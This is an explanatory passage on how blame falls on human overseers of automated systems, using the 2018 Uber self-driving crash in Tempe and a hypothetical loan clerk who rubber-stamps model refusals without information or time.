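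A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how blame can concentrate on one person. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was alone in the car. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. In 2019, a prosecutor said there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

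Vasquez had some control and therefore deserved some blame. The board found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone, and an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash. But the board also criticised Uber's safety assessments and its supervision of drivers, and Vasquez had no say in how the software classified pedestrians or whether the emergency braking was on. People also find it hard to stay alert while watching a machine that rarely needs intervention.

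The employee who confirms loan refusals in four seconds could be a clearer case of misplaced blame. Suppose the lender shows this employee only the models' decision and expects 900 confirmations an hour. The employee can't discover that the reader misread the payslip, and might lose their job for withholding confirmation without a reason. If the lender then blamed the loan refusal on "human error", it would be blaming someone who had neither the information nor the time to prevent it. If the lender had instead provided the payslips, ten minutes per file and the authority to overrule the models, it could fairly expect the employee to notice the difference between 2,400 and 2,900 euros.
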